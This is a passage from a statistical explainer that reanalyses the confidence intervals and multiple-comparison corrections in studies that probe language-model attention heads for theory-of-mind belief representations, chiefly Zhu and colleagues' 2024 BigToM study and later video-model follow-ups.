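Drawing v and t together preserves the relationship between them. If validation loss predicts test loss poorly, the recorded values will vary widely, and so will the results of choosing a seed this way.

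They used a similar bootstrap to compare designs, counting how often the best of 100 seeds from one design beat the best of 100 from another. Their preferred design beat a standard attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat a design found with AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system, 51% of the time, so those two were practically tied.

#### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers the choice of seed but not the noise from a limited test set, because every simulated seed uses test losses from the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues also compared the probes with language models. They ran each model only once, without randomness, so its interval covers only the test-set noise. The same chart shows both kinds of interval, although they measure different sources of uncertainty.

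Kramár and colleagues state that the choice of seed causes more variation than the test set does, but some parts of the loss depend on very few errors. The preferred design's false-alarm rate on very long harmless prompts was 1.23%, or ten errors in 812 prompts, with a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 2.3%. They could include both sources of variation by resampling the test prompts as well as the seeds.

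The interval also doesn't account for how the design was chosen. Kramár and colleagues chose their preferred design partly because it did well on the test data, so its test loss may be slightly too low. The bias is probably small, because they compared only about a dozen designs and many of the differences were large. An unbiased estimate would require new prompts not used to choose the seed or the design.

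## The 2024 belief-probing study worked through

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what someone else believes, even when the belief is false. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for signs of this ability in the activations of language models. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, and in an appendix they tested the best heads using 100 random seeds, confidence intervals and Bonferroni correction.

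### Stories and labels

The stories come from the BigToM benchmark. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. Zhu and colleagues combined each version with two statements about the pitcher and gave each combination two labels. One label is whether the protagonist believes the statement, and the other is whether an all-knowing observer does.

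| Version | Statement | Protagonist's label | Observer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see it | Almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see it | Oat milk | True | False |

The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads, like the model in the running example. The researchers fed it each story and statement without asking a question, and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained one logistic-regression probe per label and a third that classified inputs into the four combinations of the two labels.

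Many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist's label, but some in the middle layers scored over 80%.

### The published results

For the appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the probing on 100 data splits, one per seed. They list the ten best heads in each of the three analyses, with p-values for the null hypothesis that a head's accuracy is no higher than 75%. The table shows some of the results, in percent except for the p-values.

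| Label | Head | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Corrected p-value | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8 | 97.5 to 98.1 | 0.0000 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3 | 77.4 to 79.2 | 0.0000 | 80.7 | 76.2 |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 11 | 76.8 | 75.9 to 77.7 | 0.0013 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 10 | 76.5 | 75.6 to 77.3 | 0.0088 | 82.9 | 70.5 |
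| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 15 | 76.5 | 75.6 to 77.4 | 0.0106 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Both | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0 | 77.6 to 80.4 | 0.0000 | 84.0 | 75.3 |
| Both | Layer 12, head 24 | 78.0 | 76.3 to 79.7 | 0.0086 | 86.0 | 71.6 |

Across the repeated runs, no head reached an average of 80% for the protagonist's label, so the scores above 80% in the main text were probably lucky results from a single split.

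### Details the paper does not state

The paper does not report the number of statements the probes used, the split ratio, the significance test behind the p-values, or whether all the statements about a story stayed on the same side of a split. It also gives no reason for the 75% baseline. The instructions for Zhu and colleagues' published code list separate probing scripts for single and joint labels but also omit these details, some of which can be inferred.

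*Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reports that BigToM has 200 story templates. Zhu and colleagues tested the model's own answers on 100 stories and trained the probes on others. If they used all 100 remaining stories, with four combinations each, they had 400 labelled statements, and an 80:20 split would leave 80 for testing.

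The spread over seeds fits this guess. The interval for head 16 of layer 10 extends 0.9 points to either side of the mean, which implies a standard deviation over seeds of 0.9 × √100/1.98, or 4.5 points. The binomial standard deviation for an accuracy of 78.3% on 80 statements is 4.6 points. So the study probably had about the same design as the 1,024-head example.

The p-values fit an ordinary t-test that treats the 100 splits as independent. For head 11 of layer 10, the standard error would be 0.45 points, and

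t = (76.8 − 75)/0.45 = 4.0

This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00014. Multiplying it by ten gives 0.0014, close to the published 0.0013, whereas multiplying it by 1,024 would give 0.14. The correction therefore covered only the ten heads listed, which matches the paper's description of a correction for the top ten.

The paper ranks the heads by the same mean accuracies that it tests, and mentions no separate data for choosing them. Because the chosen heads came from a search of all 1,024, the Bonferroni correction should cover all 1,024. Even with the same t-test, only six of the ten protagonist heads would remain significant under that correction.

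### Statements from one story on both sides

The train/test split matters more than usual here because the texts come in nearly identical pairs. The two texts about Noor both end with the statement that the pitcher contains almond milk, and differ only in whether she sees the swap. They have the same label for the observer but opposite labels for the protagonist. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that memorises the first will get the second right for the observer and wrong for the protagonist.

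There is indirect evidence that this happened. When Bortoletto and colleagues reproduced the study, some accuracies in early layers were below 50%. They report that the original code raises all such accuracies to 50%. They attribute the low accuracies to overfitting, and accuracy did return to chance when they stopped training after fewer than ten iterations. But overfitting to irrelevant features would normally produce an accuracy near 50%, not clearly below it. Pairs on both sides of the split would explain the low scores. Early layers may barely encode whether Noor saw the swap, so the probe would give the test text the same label as its partner in the training set, which is the wrong label. If whole stories had stayed together, an uninformative layer should have scored about 50%.

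If this is right, the published accuracies are probably too high for the observer and too low for the protagonist. Keeping each story on one side of the split would remove both errors. Raising low scores to 50% does not affect the heads in the tables, whose accuracies are far higher, but it hides scores below 50%, which are a useful warning sign.

### The results recomputed

A fairer calculation uses the Nadeau-Bengio correction for overlapping splits and counts the probes for all three analyses as one family of 3,072 tests. It needs these assumptions:

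- Each split had 320 training and 80 test statements.
- The published intervals are 1.98 standard errors to either side of the mean, without any correction for overlap.
- The 400 statements are independent.
- The test is one-sided, as the paper's stated hypothesis implies.

For a strong head, take head 31 of layer 14, which predicts the observer's label. Its standard deviation over splits is about 1.5 points, so the corrected standard error is

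1.5 × √(1/100 + 80/320) = 0.77 points

Its accuracy of 97.8% is about 30 standard errors above 75%, and no plausible correction for the number of tests would change the result.

Head 15 of layer 10 is one of the weaker heads for the protagonist's label. Its standard deviation is 4.5 points and its corrected standard error 2.3, so

t = (76.5 − 75)/2.3 = 0.65

The p-value is 0.26 before correcting for the number of heads and 1 after. The table adds the best head from each of the other analyses, again in percent except for the p-values.

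| Label | Head | Published interval | Recomputed interval | Corrected p-value against 75% | Corrected p-value against guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.5 to 98.1 | 96.3 to 99.3 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 16 | 77.4 to 79.2 | 73.7 to 82.9 | 1 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Protagonist | Layer 10, head 15 | 75.6 to 77.4 | 71.9 to 81.1 | 1 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
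| Both | Layer 12, head 27 | 77.6 to 80.4 | 71.9 to 86.1 | 1 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on the single labels and 25% on the joint label. Each recomputed confidence interval is for an individual head and is not adjusted for selecting the best heads.

So the evidence that some heads predict the protagonist's label better than guessing is very strong. Searching many heads for the best one doesn't explain the result, since the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would average only about 59% over 100 splits. If the four results for each story were perfectly correlated, the standard error for head 16 would double, but its corrected p-value against guessing would still be about 0.00003.

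The results do not statistically support the claim that accuracy exceeds 75% for the protagonist's label or for both labels together. Even the best protagonist head has a p-value of 0.08 before any correction for multiple tests. It would need an accuracy of about 85% to be significant after correction for the full family of tests. The unknown split ratio makes little difference. With a 90:10 split, head 16 would have an uncorrected p-value of 0.02, which would not be significant even under the paper's own correction for ten heads.

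### What the probes may have picked up

A head that distinguishes bad outcomes from good ones could predict the observer's label without following the story. The true statement always describes the situation after the event, and the event usually spoils something. In about 30 of the 33 stories the paper prints for one of its comparisons, something is damaged, lost or made unsuitable, as when a net tears, flowers wilt or a fox steals the eggs.

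Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, predicted the observer's label with 95% accuracy. They consider this a sign that models represent the observer's beliefs well, but probes on such a small model could also score this high by using a shortcut or memorising story-statement pairs. Their check with randomly permuted labels gave chance accuracy, but this rules out neither explanation, because shuffling removes the effects of both. A probe on the statement without the story would test for the shortcut. Giving each pair its own random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would test for memorisation.

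The protagonist's label is harder to predict by a shortcut because it depends on the combination of whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement describes the new situation. If a head carries these facts as two separate signals, a linear probe computes their weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. To classify all four cases correctly, the sum would have to be above the threshold for "saw, new" and "did not see, old", and below it for "saw, old" and "did not see, new". This is impossible because each pair of cases includes each value of both signals once, so the two pairs have the same combined total. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

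This would be a good reason to test against 75%, although the paper does not give it. Logistic regression would usually fall well short of that limit, because its best fit to four equally common cases gives each one a probability of 50%. An accuracy of 78% is therefore evidence of more than two separate signals, even if it is not significantly above 75%.

The limit does not apply to the joint probe, which computes a separate score for each of the four cases. It can identify all four from two separate signals, so it could reach 100% on a head that has not computed what Noor believes. The published tables fit this explanation. A correct joint answer includes the correct label for the protagonist, so the joint probe gets that label right at least 79% of the time on head 27 of layer 12. But this head is missing from the top ten for the protagonist's label alone, so the direct probe averaged no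 more than 76.5% on it. The lists for the two probes have no heads in common.

### Some heads, or these heads

The paper concludes that a specific subset of heads can predict beliefs. Its results are much stronger evidence that such heads exist than that the listed heads are the most accurate. The ten protagonist heads have mean accuracies between 76.5% and 78.3%, a range smaller than the corrected standard error of any one of them. A different set of 100 stories could easily reorder them or replace some with heads that just missed the list.

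The layer is a safer conclusion, since all ten heads are in layer 10. But the heads are not ten independent findings, because groups of four neighbouring heads in Mistral-7B share their keys and values. Heads 16 and 17, for example, differ only in their queries and hence in what they attend to. Three other pairs on the list also share keys and values.

The paper's best evidence that the ranking is more than luck comes from a second benchmark, ToMi, whose stories follow quite different templates. Zhu and colleagues ran joint probes on both benchmarks, averaged each head's accuracy over 100 seeds, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of accuracies. Luck on one set of stories should not carry over to the other. But the correlation covers all the heads, so much of it may come from the difference between early and middle layers. It also does not show that the order within the top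 ten is reliable.

They also steered the model by shifting the outputs of 16 top-ranked heads in a direction taken from the joint probe. On 100 false-belief stories, accuracy rose from 33% to 66%. Steering corrected 33 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. The probability of such a one-sided result is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if changes in either direction are equally likely. On true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, partly because more answers were invalid. The researchers chose the number of heads and the steering strength by a search, but did not report which stories they used for it. Tuning on the test stories could have exaggerated the gain but is unlikely to have produced all of it.

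Steering the same top-ranked heads in random directions had almost no effect, which shows that the direction matters. Showing that these heads are better than others would require a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

### Replication in other models

Bortoletto and colleagues probed the residual stream at each layer of 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They did not probe individual heads, so the study does not test whether particular heads recur. Accuracy for the protagonist's label reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning a model for chat raised this accuracy by up to 29 points. Adding random words or an irrelevant statement to the prompt generally lowered it, while accuracy for the observer's label stayed high.

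Every probe used a random seed of zero. With the L-BFGS solver, other seeds would have changed the results only by changing the split. A gap of 29 points is probably too large to be due to one split, but the smaller differences between prompts need confidence intervals.

Steering selected heads helped less in their models than in Mistral. In Llama-2-13B-chat, it raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 56% to 65%. A method that shifts the residual stream, without training probes or choosing heads, raised it to 94%. The layer and strength used for this method vary between scores, so selection may have inflated its results, but the gap is large. Steering may therefore not require finding the right heads.

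### How later studies reported uncertainty

Researchers have since extended the method to models that process video, with less attention to uncertainty. For *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues built GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with descriptions. Two agents move between rooms, and a closed door can stop one of them from seeing what happens. The researchers probed every head of LLaVA-Next-Video, ranked the heads by accuracy and steered the best ones. They show the accuracies as a heat map but report no intervals, repeated seeds or correction for the number of heads for the probing.

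These would have been useful, because the data set for the probes had only 148 samples, of which 25%, or 37, were for validation. If each sample provides one test result and a model has 1,024 uninformative heads, the best head will score about 76% on average. With Bonferroni correction, a head would need 31 of 37 correct, or 84%, to be significant. The samples are also not independent, since all 1,296 videos use the same 27 maps. A random split would put the same maps in both the training and validation sets.

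In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used real videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, with questions about that person's goals, beliefs and next actions. They trained one set of probes to distinguish normal videos from subtly altered ones that mislead the model, and another to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They again showed every head's validation accuracy as a heat map and steered the top-ranked heads, but their account of the probing includes no confidence intervals or correction for multiple comparisons.

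The chance level for the answers depends on the ratio of correct to incorrect options in the data. The questions are multiple choice, and the researchers treat the correct option as a positive example and the incorrect ones as negative examples. If the probes saw three wrong answers for every right one, always predicting "wrong" would score 75%.
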